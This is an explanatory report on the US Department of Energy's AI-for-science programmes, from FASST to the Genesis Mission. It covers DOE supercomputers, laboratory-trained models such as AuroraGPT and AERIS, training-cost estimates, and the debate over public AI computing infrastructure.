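# The US Department of Energy's AI-for-science programmes at the SC supercomputing conference

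## The department's AI programme, from FASST to the Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy (DOE) funds 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from particle physics and materials research to maintaining the country's nuclear weapons. The laboratories also operate several of the world's largest supercomputers. Since 2024, DOE has put forward two programmes for using artificial intelligence (AI) in science. It proposed Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) under President Biden but never received funding for it. President Trump created FASST's replacement, the Genesis Mission, by executive order on November 24, 2025.

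Each November the laboratories show their computing work at SC, the International Conference for High Performance Computing, Networking, Storage, and Analysis, which is part research meeting and part trade fair. SC24 took place in Atlanta, SC25 in St. Louis, and SC26 in Chicago, from November 15 to 20, 2026. The November edition of the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by speed, also comes out at SC. To be ranked, a machine must solve a very large set of simultaneous linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, a high-precision format. Solving for n unknowns takes roughly (2/3)n³ operations, and the machine's score is that number divided by the running time. An exascale machine performs at least 10^18 (a billion billion) operations a second.

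DOE has three such machines. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first exascale system on the list in 2022. Aurora is at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, mainly serves the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. El Capitan took first place from Frontier at SC24 and, as LLNL (2025) reported, kept it at SC25 with a score of about 1.81 exaflops (10^18 operations a second), compared with about 1.35 for Frontier and 1.01 for Aurora.

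A machine that ranks high on the Top500 is not necessarily the largest for AI, because, as Glenn Lockwood (2025) notes in *SC'25 recap*, China has stopped submitting results and the big AI and cloud companies never really started. Lockwood is a supercomputing engineer who writes a long account of the conference each year. He works for the storage company VAST Data and previously worked for Microsoft, where he tried to sell cloud partnerships to the laboratories. This background is relevant to some of the opinions below.

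### FASST, the proposal of 2024

DOE launched FASST in May 2024. According to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024), the plan was to create models for science, energy and national security, and to learn what makes a model trustworthy. FASST grew out of several years of workshops in which DOE consulted more than 1,300 researchers.

Rick Stevens, who leads computing research at Argonne, argued for it in a set of slides from the same year, *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*. He said that American companies were clearly ahead in commercial AI but would not by themselves meet the needs of basic science or weapons work. He also argued that the government was spending too little on AI that was neither commercial nor military, and had paid more attention to AI's risks than to using it. He added that regulators would need experts independent of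 the industry, and that DOE, as a neutral party, could supply them.

Stevens was arguing for money that his own laboratory stood to receive. His point about equipment is hard to dispute, since DOE then had four of the world's fastest supercomputers. It is less obvious that a public programme could keep up with the companies. Stevens's slides show industry overtaking universities as the main source of significant machine-learning systems, and they list 327 authors for a single Meta model, Llama 3. He took this as a reason to treat AI as "big science", like nuclear and high-energy physics, where no single university could pay for the equipment.

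DOE published its plan on July 16, 2024, in the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Lockwood summarised its four pillars in his notes on the programme:

- AI-ready data. DOE would take the data from its experiments and simulations, classified and unclassified, and turn them into a repository for government, industry and scientists. Lockwood's comment on the term "AI-ready" was "whatever that means".
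- Computing. DOE would build a new generation of energy-efficient AI supercomputers, tie them together through ESnet, its research network, and bring in companies as partners.
- Models. The laboratories would train "safe, secure, and trustworthy" models for science.
- Applications. Researchers would use the models in particular fields.

Stevens's slides show how the pillars were meant to connect. DOE's exascale machines would train two families of foundation models, one for open science and one for national security, on general text, computer code and scientific data from fields such as fusion, climate and cosmology. (A foundation model is trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.) The laboratories would tune these into smaller models for jobs like running experiments automatically, speeding up simulations, or working back from a desired property to a material that has it.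 Stevens sketched eleven candidate models, including ones for the power grid, nuclear security and carbon management.

The Department of Energy AI Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, was to provide the money. Utility Dive reported the amount as $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. By comparison, a Senate roadmap that Stevens cited had called for $32 billion a year for non-defence AI across the whole government. The bill lapsed when Congress adjourned in January 2025.

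DOE's public request for information on how to build FASST closed on November 11, 2024, six days before SC24 opened in Atlanta. When the laboratories gave their AI talks there, FASST had a roadmap and a pending bill but no budget. Lockwood wrote that month that he could give no schedule for it "because it is not funded". But the laboratories already had their own AI work under way, such as AuroraGPT, Argonne's project to train language models for science.

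### SC25, one week early

By SC25 in St. Louis, for which more than 16,000 people registered, the administration had changed and FASST was gone. In late October, before the conference, DOE had announced new AI machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne (Lux, Equinox and Solstice) under what it called public-private partnerships. Lockwood asked colleagues in government computing centres and at cloud companies what the partnerships involved and found that nobody really knew.

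Darío Gil, the DOE's under secretary for science, spoke at the department's SC25 booth on November 19. Stevens gave a talk titled "The DOE AI Initiatives" in the session that unveils the Top500. Lockwood described the talk as short and awkward, and said it "amounted to Stevens saying he had nothing to say". Trump signed the Genesis order the following Monday, after the conference had ended. Lockwood suspected that the White House had meant to announce Genesis before the conference but ran a week late, leaving Stevens with nothing to present. The dates fit, but this is a guess by an audience member.

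### How the Genesis Mission works

Trump's Executive Order 14363 put DOE in charge of a programme to double the productivity of American science within a decade. DOE draws up a list of problems, builds a shared computing platform, and pays research teams to use it to work on the problems.

The list began with six broad areas, which Lockwood quotes from the order: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. DOE turned these into 26 National Science and Technology Challenges. By the first anniversary there were 33, and 20 federal agencies were taking part, according to DOE's *FACT SHEET* (2026) of November 24. One challenge described in Burt's (2026) *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* is to find the root causes of chronic disease, using data from health, environmental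 and science agencies. Others are to detect biological threats early, design weapons systems faster, and create laboratories that AI runs on its own.

The order names the shared system the American Science and Security Platform. It is supposed to give a research team one place to find computers, data and AI tools that now sit at separate laboratories under separate rules. The platform's American Science Cloud will hold scientific data and AI models and connect them to the laboratories' machines, while a consortium of laboratories builds the models. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), teams that win awards get access to software for running AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), commercial AI models and supercomputer time.

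Companies supply much of this. DOE has signed agreements with 24 of them, including NVIDIA, AMD, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the same outlet, "The government is not going to design the new biggest machines". This differs considerably from the FASST roadmap, in which DOE itself was to build the next generation of AI supercomputers.

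In March 2026 DOE offered $293 million for work on 21 of the challenges. It received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. On July 22, at a Genesis Mission summit in Washington, it named 278 winners. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations 4. The largest award, $60 million over three years, was for a project to speed up the building of nuclear plants and cut their running costs. DOE noted that it was selecting teams for negotiation and could still withdraw.

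The July projects involved 342 institutions, including 157 companies and 142 universities. Burt gives almost the same numbers for the membership of the Genesis Mission Consortium, the body through which partners join the programme, which looks like a mix-up between the two groups.

The second round followed on October 8, with twelve larger "Phase II" awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, and six smaller ones. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a total of 297 projects, though the July and October batches add up to 296. The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin of its SPARC fusion device, meaning a simulation detailed enough to help run the real one. A team at the University of California San Diego will make a database of RNA structures five times larger, for others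 to train models on. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will lead work on a common system for designing and running particle accelerators.

Most of these teams are at an early stage. In mid-October Argonne held a three-day hackathon to get them onto the platform. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* (2026), the aim was for every team to leave with "a strong starting point" for moving its work there. Many winners therefore still had to join the platform three months after the first awards.

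The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has advised DOE to choose challenges with measurable results. Some of the programme's goals meet that standard better than others. Anyone can check whether the RNA database has grown fivefold. GridFM 2.0, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, is meant to simulate up to a billion power-grid scenarios in 24 hours. That target is also easy to check, but it measures computing speed, and meeting it would be little evidence that grid planners make better decisions. The headline goal, doubling the productivity of science, is the hardest to test because economists have argued for decades over how to measure that productivity.

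### SC26 and the arrival of agents

SC26 drew more than 23,000 people, over 40% more than the year before. DOE's main Genesis news that autumn was the October awards, announced five weeks before the conference, and the anniversary fact sheet, released four days after it closed. Lockwood (2026), in *SC'26 recap*, called SC26 "the year of agents" and counted at least nine sessions on agents in the main programme.

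The Genesis platform offers agents to hundreds of teams who will run them on shared machines, so it matters how agents use those machines. In one of the talks Lockwood liked best, a Harvard group compared agents with people on a supercomputer. Five times a second, the group recorded which programs were running on the login nodes, the shared computers where users prepare their work. Agents called file-handling tools 49 times as often as humans did, and searched through whole directory trees 7.9 times as often. Lockwood's explanation is that the models learned from developers working on their own laptops, where reading every file on the disk affects nobody else.

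He also found that some of the most sophisticated centres were the least prepared for agents, while some mid-sized ones with less-expert users had the most experience. He did not name DOE's laboratories when he said this, and he warned that he had seen only the sessions he picked in advance. Another observer, the Futurum Group analyst Burke (2026), suggests in *SC26* that narrow scientific targets were pushing buyers towards smaller systems better suited to those targets. If Burke is right, a programme of 297 mostly modest projects may need easy access to medium-sized machines more than another record-breaking supercomputer.

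### What Genesis kept from FASST

Much of FASST continued under new names. DOE's March 2026 slides, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, list infrastructure, data, models and partnerships as pillars, a list close to FASST's. By November DOE had regrouped them into challenges, platform and workforce.

| FASST, 2024 | Genesis Mission, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI-ready data, classified and unclassified | Scientific data within the shared platform and the American Science Cloud | Kept |
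| New AI supercomputers, ESnet, company partnerships | Laboratory machines, shared machines and company cloud services | Kept, with a larger role for companies |
| "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" models for science | Models from the laboratories and from companies | Kept, without safety in the title |
| Applications across scientific fields | 33 named challenges | Renamed and made more specific |
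| Scientific talent as a hoped-for outcome | Workforce as a pillar | Promoted |
| Clean energy as a hoped-for outcome | Nuclear power, fusion, geothermal energy, critical minerals | Heading dropped, some of the content kept |

The order's six areas do not include climate or carbon management, which were both on Stevens's list of models. Safety work is no longer prominent, but DOE still lists testing AI models for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers among its activities.

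Between July and October 2026, DOE switched from "AI" to "Super Intelligence", or SI, in its announcements. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything, but DOE's *What is Super Intelligence?*, which occupies the web address of the old FASST page, defines SI as a field that includes "machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations, or decisions". This is nearly the same as the definition of artificial intelligence in US law, and it would cover a program that forecasts the next day's electricity demand. The page also credits DOE with laying the foundations of SI in the 1960s. When DOE announces an "SI supercomputer", it means a supercomputer for AI, and the new label implies no new capability.

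### The money, and where it comes from

Unlike FASST, which would have brought DOE about $12 billion of new money, the Genesis order brought none. It directed agencies to launch joint funding opportunities "subject to available appropriations", meaning with money Congress had already approved or would approve later. Lockwood concluded at the time that the order "appears to recolor existing money".

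Some of the new money predates Genesis. The budget law of July 2025 gave DOE $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and begin building models with industry, and it named the American Science Cloud as the means of sharing them. In December 2025 DOE presented more than $320 million of investments, including the cloud and the model consortium, as part of Genesis. The $293 million call for projects that followed was about an eighth of what FASST would have received in a single year. The $159 million awarded in October probably belongs to the same call, so adding the two figures would count some money twice.

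Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the July summit that more than $5 billion in federal commitments would go to expanding Genesis. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports that this is a sum across federal agencies, so it is not DOE's budget for the programme. The commitments can also include money that agencies already planned to spend on similar research. The $2.5 billion that DOE says it has secured from its partners consists of AI tools and computing resources. Microsoft's share, for example, is $40 million in credits for its cloud and AI services over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support.

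It is also unclear how much of the funding in DOE's October announcements is due to Genesis. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports $96 million for early-career researchers alongside the Phase II awards. DOE has funded early-career scientists since 2010, so that money may have little to do with Genesis.

If most of the money for Genesis is not new, it must come from existing budgets, and by late 2026 there were reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to it. A year earlier, Lockwood had feared something similar: that DOE would pay cloud companies for AI computing out of the budget for its next scientific supercomputers, until the centres that run those machines dwindled. He called this conjecture, and he had a personal stake in the subject because he had failed to interest the same centres in Microsoft's cloud.

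Gil "pushed back" on the reports in an interview with Clare Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, which the American Institute of Physics published on November 20, the last day of SC26. He also described a larger ambition for the programme, an "Internet of Science". The disagreement is partly about labels, since a physics project that adds an AI component and wins a Genesis award may count as either a loss or a gain for physics. Settling it would require spending figures for each DOE research programme before and after the order. DOE's anniversary totals of projects, institutions and partner contributions do not show what other programmes gave up.

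## Foundation models trained at the national laboratories

In both FASST and Genesis, DOE has used "foundation models for science" to mean two very different kinds of model. Some are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which the laboratories train on scientific papers and code as well as ordinary text to help with research in general. Others are much smaller and cover a single field. They learn from instrument readings or simulation output and produce results such as weather forecasts or protein sequences.

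In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, his public reply to DOE's request for information in 2024, Lockwood complained that the department's experts often conflated the two. He described talks in which speakers promised models with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), then cited papers about models with a few billion as proof of success. He estimated that one of the smaller models trains in a couple of hours, while one of the largest would occupy a whole DOE supercomputer for months.

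### AuroraGPT and the Trillion Parameter Consortium

Argonne named its language model for science, AuroraGPT, after the laboratory's Aurora supercomputer. The laboratory pays for the project out of its internal research funds, according to *AuroraGPT*, a set of slides by an Argonne computer scientist (Thakur, 2025). Argonne plans a series of increasingly powerful models, leading to one that can handle several kinds of data and reason about cause and effect. The project also includes an experiment to find out whether a model gets better at science when full scientific papers and structured data are added to the ordinary web text it is trained on.

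To prepare that material, the team set out to collect about 100 million papers, many of them PDFs with formulas and figures. Its software estimates how hard each document will be to read and chooses a method that uses more computation for the harder ones. Other software removes duplicates, because models tend to memorise repeated text. The team also has to convert databases of molecules and genes into prose. Simple templates produced too much repetition, so the team had language models describe each record, with instructions to keep to its facts.

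AuroraGPT's planned size has varied. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* described a one-trillion-parameter system. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's later project summary, *AuroraGPT*, gave a range from 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters and presented the work as a pilot for the models that FASST envisioned. For SC24, Argonne scheduled a featured talk on AuroraGPT by Ian Foster, its director of data science and learning, at DOE's booth.

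The models Argonne has actually trained are much smaller. *AuroraGPT* (Foreman, 2025) presented two in December 2025. One has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 7 trillion tokens. Training used 64 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes for the first model and up to 520 for the second. Foreman, who helps lead the training, attributed the difficulties to new hardware, AI software that did not fully support it, and a network and file system that became unreliable at large scale. In June 2026 the team was still comparing training methods on 2-billion- and 20-billion-parameter versions.

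Foreman's charts show that training was stable, but not whether the scientific papers helped, which the experiment was meant to test. Researchers can use AuroraGPT through Argonne's inference service, which runs language models on the laboratory's own computers, but they can also choose from about 25 models from elsewhere, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Meta's Llama.

Aurora has trained larger language models for short periods. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 220-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The larger model was trained to test whether the software could handle its size, and 100 billion tokens is far too few to train it fully.

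Argonne also leads the Trillion Parameter Consortium, an international group of more than 80 laboratories, universities and companies, including NVIDIA, Intel and Japan's RIKEN institute. The consortium aims to build a community around large generative models for science, start joint projects and train researchers. It organised a half-day workshop at SC24 and held its own conference in 2026. The activities Thakur describes are meetings, hackathons and seminars, and do not include building a trillion-parameter model.

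### AERIS, a weather model

Argonne has clearer results from AERIS, a model of the smaller kind that forecasts global weather. Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025) described it in *AERIS* in September 2025, two months before SC25. They trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

ERA5 is an hourly record, but the team used only one snapshot every six hours, on a global grid of 720 by 1,440 points. At each point, AERIS takes in five surface quantities, including temperature, wind and pressure, and five atmospheric quantities at each of 13 heights, or 70 values in total. It also uses incoming sunlight, terrain height and a map of land and sea. The team trained it on data from 1979 to 2018 and kept 2020 for testing.

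AERIS is a diffusion model, like many image generators. During training, the team took the true change in the weather from one snapshot to the next and mixed it with random noise:

x_t = cos(t) · x₀ + sin(t) · z

Here x₀ is the true change, z is the noise, and t runs from 0 (no noise) to π/2 (only noise). The network receives this mixture and the earlier snapshot, and learns to predict cos(t) · z − sin(t) · x₀. Subtracting sin(t) times that prediction from cos(t) times the mixture recovers the true change. To make a forecast, AERIS starts from pure noise, removes it in ten steps, adds the resulting change to the current weather, and repeats from there. Different starting noise gives a different plausible forecast, so 50 runs give a range of outcomes.

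Each snapshot has about a million grid points, too many for a large model to process on one node. AERIS compares each point only with others in the same square window, 30 or 60 points wide, so the team could give different windows to different nodes. The windows shift every other layer so that information can spread between them. In the 40-billion-parameter version, 36 nodes shared the windows, and 20 such groups each handled a different stage of the network, as on an assembly line. Within a node, the 12 processor units divided up the points of each window. One copy of the model thus took 36 × 20 = 720 nodes, and 14 copies, each working on different snapshots, took 10,080.

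| AERIS version (parameters) | Aurora nodes | Sustained speed (exaflops) | Share of the chips' peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1,920 | 1.1 | 21.6% |
| 13 billion | 7,680 | 5.8 | 28.8% |
| 40 billion | 10,080 | 10.21 | 38.4% |
| 80 billion | 8,320 | 5.27 | 24% |

The AERIS team called its 10.21 exaflops the highest speed yet in AI for science. That is about ten times Aurora's Top500 score, mainly because AERIS does most of its arithmetic in a 16-bit format, while the Top500 requires 64-bit.

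The forecasts came from the smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters. The team ran 50 forecasts from each of 155 starting dates in 2020. Over 14 days, the model matched or beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the variables compared, and it was competitive with GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind. It also produced realistic weather for 90 days, whereas GenCast becomes unstable after two weeks at this resolution. Five days ahead, its average forecast correctly had Hurricane Laura reaching land in Louisiana.

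These are good results for a small model, but they cover a single year, and the team chose the hurricane and heatwave examples itself. The 50 forecasts were also too similar to one another, so they understated the uncertainty. AERIS would need further training on ECMWF's operational data before a weather service could use it. Nobody yet knows how much better the larger versions forecast. The 13-billion-parameter version is small by the standards of language models, but training it fully would take about a week on an exascale machine.

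### ModCon

DOE now pays for more single-field models through the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), the Genesis group that builds models. Stevens directs it, according to the Department of Energy's *ModCon AIExpo* (2026), and all 17 laboratories take part. Foster's *Agentic AI & Science* (May 2026) lists 14 initial teams. Fusion-FM at Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory works on magnetic fusion, Prometheus at Idaho National Laboratory on nuclear power, and GridAI at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory on the power grid. Central groups give the teams data standards, tools for building agents, and help with contracts and intellectual property.

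Foster gave each team's subject and home laboratory but no results. DOE had chosen the teams only the previous October. ModCon also plans a leaderboard of models that would make it easier to see which work.

MProt-DPO, an earlier Argonne-led system, designs proteins for chosen traits such as stability. It was a finalist at SC24 for the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing. Foreman's slides show a 3.5-billion-parameter version running across about 38,400 GPUs.

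### Should DOE train the largest models?

Lockwood thought it should not. He argued that a language model tuned for one field is "simply not as good as" a larger general one, and that companies were already training the larger ones at scales DOE could not match. He thought DOE's best asset was its scientific data, and that it should use the data to train small models. The companies' large models could help through distillation, in which a large model generates examples for a small one to learn from.

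His argument about cost rests on a figure that anyone can check. He estimated that training Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, would take Frontier at least three to six months with no other work on the machine. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to run the token through the model and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The slides by Stevens include a second term, for comparing tokens with one another, but it adds less than a tenth here. Meta used about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total is

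6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Frontier has 37,632 GPUs. Hatanpää and colleagues report a 16-bit peak of 383 trillion operations a second for the same chip in a Finnish machine, so Frontier's peak is 14.4 exaflops. At that speed the job would take 30 days, but no real training run reaches the peak. It would take 87 days at 35% efficiency and 152 days at 20%, or roughly three to five months. Lockwood's estimate of six months is reasonable, though it implies an efficiency of only about 17%.

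In 2023 Sajal Dash and colleagues at Oak Ridge tested what efficiency is realistic by timing the training of a trillion-parameter language model on 3,072 of Frontier's GPUs. They reached about 32% of peak. The team measured speed and did not produce a finished model, although people sometimes cite the work as evidence that DOE has trained a trillion-parameter model. The test used only a twelfth of the machine, and efficiency usually falls as a run grows.

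Lockwood's figure is right for Llama 3.1, but many newer large models need fewer operations for their size because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Trinity Large, from the American company Arcee, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Whole of Frontier, at 35% to 20% efficiency |
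|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 5 to 8 hours |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 to 5 days |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 87 to 152 days |

Models like Trinity are harder to run efficiently, so the real time would probably be longer. Still, a few days or weeks of Frontier is a much smaller request than several months. Trinity cost about $20 million, a third of the largest Genesis award in July (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). Switzerland has also used a public supercomputer to produce a finished language model much larger than AuroraGPT. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how engineers there trained the model, Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters.

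Lockwood's claim that larger general models always perform better has at least one apparent exception. *AstroMLab 3* (2024), from a project that used Oak Ridge's computers, reports that an astronomy model with 8 billion parameters performed at the level of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. However, the group's benchmark uses multiple-choice questions drawn from review articles, so the result is weak evidence of which model is more useful in research.

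His claim about data is also less certain than it looks, because AERIS, the laboratories' best-documented small model, was trained on public European data. Argonne contributed the computer and a better way of spreading the training work across it.

The laboratories give several reasons for training their own language models. Stevens expects such models to condense millions of papers, propose hypotheses and write instructions for robotic laboratories. Thakur lists datasets, software and a better understanding of where existing models fail among the intended results, all of which would be useful even if AuroraGPT never matched a commercial model. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* adds that a laboratory may need to run a model on its own computers, keep the same version for years, and avoid depending on a company's online service.

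That last reason is a strong one for having a model's weights (its trained parameters) but not for training a model from scratch, because Argonne's service already runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on laboratory machines. DOE's better argument is that it wants American models with a documented history. Several of the models on Argonne's service in 2025 came from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

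### What the laboratories chose in 2025 and 2026

DOE's latest plan for a language model follows part of Lockwood's advice. On July 22, 2026, DOE announced Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific research. Arcee says in *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) that it has secured the computing power and will train the model. The laboratories help build the model and supply expertise. On August 7, the Department of Energy (2026) invited universities, companies and other groups to contribute data and adapt the model to particular fields.

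Much of the training will imitate the untidy parts of research. Arcee will build "workbenches" with material such as old Fortran code, half-finished simulations and conflicting logs. The model will have to choose the next test, recover when a tool fails, and leave a record that another scientist can check. Contributors had until September 14 to deliver the first set of these tasks, so the model was still being built two months before SC26.

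DOE has also turned to other companies. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in May that Reflection AI, another American open-weight developer, would provide models at the laboratories. In July, Meta described how Genesis projects at Lawrence Berkeley use its models.

Scientists at the laboratories had been using commercial models well before this. On February 28, 2025, about 1,500 of them, at nine laboratories, tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic on more than 2,800 of their own problems. Afterwards a researcher at Brookhaven credited OpenAI's o3-mini-high with deriving an equation in statistical mechanics that nobody had solved before, despite "quite a few errors" in its answers. *Adding New Capability in Existing Scientific Application with LLM Assistance* (2025), from Argonne, acknowledges OpenAI's models for generating code, along with two open-weight models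 at RIKEN.

A system of agents can use both large and small models, which makes the choice between them less stark. Foster described an Argonne project to design short proteins that kill bacteria without harming human cells. There are about 10²⁶ possible proteins of 20 amino acids, far too many to test one by one. In the prototype, one agent collected abstracts from a medical database and had ChatGPT suggest what each protein might do. Other agents predicted the proteins' structures and discarded weak candidates. The design also allows for simulations on a supercomputer and experiments by robots. Foster expects agents like these to replace people as the main users of research computers, and he asked how that would affect demand for the machines and the rules for sharing them.

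## The case for DOE supercomputers as public AI infrastructure

Outside scientists can already apply for time on most of DOE's large computers. Some people want the government to go further and provide computing for AI as a public service. Their argument has three steps:

1. AI research needs more computing power than most universities, small companies and public agencies can afford.
2. DOE already runs some of the world's largest computers and opens many of them to outside researchers.
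3. DOE should therefore turn these machines into a national resource for AI.

DOE had a similar ambition for FASST. In its 2024 request for information, which Lockwood quotes, the department asked how the laboratories could "provide a national AI capability for the public interest".

Sitaraman and Pascal made a broader version of the argument in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, released the paper on September 27, 2024, seven weeks before SC24. They wanted the government to own and run data centres, cloud services, datasets and models alongside private ones, and to regulate AI companies like public utilities. For example, the government might stop a cloud provider from developing its own models, as the United States once stopped railways from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried.

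They gave two main reasons for public ownership. Companies invest too little in unprofitable work, such as research on poverty or AI safety, and a government with only a few suppliers can be overcharged or cut off. Their example of such dependence was Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite service that Ukraine's army relied on. With its own machines, the government could do the work itself whenever companies' offers were poor.

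Sitaraman and Pascal thought FASST was a step in the right direction but too small. President Biden's budget had requested $455 million for it, and they doubted this would cover even its national security work. They also noted that FASST would probably depend on private cloud services and data centres.

### How researchers get computing time

Scientists who plan to publish their results do not pay to use DOE's computers, but they must compete for allocations of computing time. The largest competition, INCITE, awards up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora. It opens once a year to researchers from universities, companies and laboratories in any country, whether or not DOE funds their work. Reviewers judge the science, and the computing centres check that the applicant's software can make good use of a very large machine. A second competition favours projects close to DOE's missions, and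 the centres keep some time for newcomers and short trials. El Capitan is not part of this system because it is used for nuclear weapons work.

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in Berkeley, another DOE centre, mainly serves researchers whom DOE already funds. Lockwood compared ERCAP, its process for allocating computing time, to the way investors who fund a new AI company also introduce it to a supplier of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. He thought DOE should keep that approach but change how it chooses AI projects. He wanted the reviewers to include AI experts from outside government, because scientists in other fields might approve an idea that AI researchers already know to be flawed. He also wanted faster decisions, even if more projects failed.

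The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation, connects American researchers and teachers with computing, data and training from a pool that several agencies and companies supply, whereas an INCITE winner gets time on a particular DOE machine. When Sitaraman and Pascal wrote, NAIRR was a pilot that could support only a few projects. They argued that it was not truly public because it relied on the dominant AI companies to contribute resources. The bill to make it permanent also left open whether the computers would be public or private.

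### Objections from the industry side

Lockwood answered the Vanderbilt paper almost line by line in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He was still at Microsoft when the paper came out, which gave him a reason to favour industry, but he had also worked at a DOE laboratory and knew how the government buys computers.

Lockwood's main objection was about staff. Sitaraman and Pascal expected public AI to attract "mission-driven" people who would cost less than consultants and could judge whether contractors were charging a fair price. Lockwood thought such people did not exist in AI. He argued that the government would have to pay its best AI staff more than the president earns, and that it would also need a clear mission and a workplace that rewards its strongest people.

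The comparison with the president's salary matters less for DOE than for most agencies. Contractors employ the staff at nearly all of its laboratories, so federal pay scales do not set their salaries. Under this arrangement, Lockwood's employer kept paying him when Congress failed to pass a budget. He left anyway, partly because he thought DOE's computing plans were drifting away from the rest of the industry. The laboratories can pay more than a federal office, but they still have to compete with AI companies.

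Lockwood also thought DOE bought computers too slowly. It invited bids for Frontier in 2018, and the machine first appeared on the Top500 in June 2022. He said Microsoft had made a similar jump in computing power in less than half the time Oak Ridge took, and noted that xAI, Musk's AI company, went from installing its first rack to running its first job in under three weeks. The Vanderbilt paper claimed that in-house work is faster than contracting, but offered no example from supercomputing. DOE has since provided better evidence that it can move quickly by building Lux, which went from announcement to the Top500 in about thirteen months. That figure somewhat overstates Lux's speed, since negotiations came before the announcement and AMD was already selling the chips.

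The objection that DOE has little power in the chip market is harder to answer. Lockwood pointed to a financial filing in which NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, attributed almost half of a quarter's revenue to four customers. Each bought more than DOE's main computing programmes could afford. At SC25 he saw the effect on supercomputing centres, which had to wait for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips until the large AI companies had received theirs. Sitaraman and Pascal argued that a public option would add competition, but it would do so mainly in cloud services and models, because a government data centre would still need chips from NVIDIA or AMD.

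Lockwood suggested that DOE could improve its position by buying together with other agencies that have similar needs. Chip makers are also still designing for science. According to ADMIN Magazine's *SC25 Highlights*, AMD is splitting its next generation of GPUs into one version for AI and another for the 64-bit arithmetic that many simulations use. The 64-bit version helps scientists who need precise calculations, but it does not give DOE more influence over the AI version.

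Lockwood opposed some public computing, but he called the DOE and National Science Foundation programmes "the closest thing to a national AI infrastructure today" and criticised the Vanderbilt paper for overlooking them. He thought they worked because the government bought from companies instead of trying to build everything itself. The partnerships DOE announced a year later went further in that direction than he had expected.

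### Lux, Equinox and Solstice

The three AI machines DOE announced about three weeks before SC25 come from public-private partnerships, in which a company and DOE share the cost and use of a computer on laboratory land.

The Department of Energy (2025) announced two machines for Oak Ridge on October 27, Lux and the larger Discovery. DOE said the new partnership model would let it build Lux, due in early 2026, at record speed. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that DOE would buy Discovery in the traditional way and receive it in 2028. DOE had publicly begun that purchase in 2023.

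According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, AMD leads the Lux project and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) builds the machine. The laboratory argued that it was well suited to the partnership because it can collect and maintain nationally important data. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs the laboratory's supercomputers, describes AMD as "co-investing with DOE" and says Lux will serve its users. The facility also presents Lux as the first major addition to DOE's computing for Genesis, although DOE announced the machine four weeks before Genesis existed.

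The financial terms are less clear. Jon Peddie Research puts the combined public and private investment in Lux and Discovery at $1 billion, without breaking that figure down by machine or partner. AMD named the cloud company Oracle as one of Lux's developers in 2025, but Lockwood found that references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026. He understands that AMD will buy time on Lux from Oak Ridge at roughly the laboratory's cost. If he is right, Oak Ridge controls the machine even if it does not legally own it.

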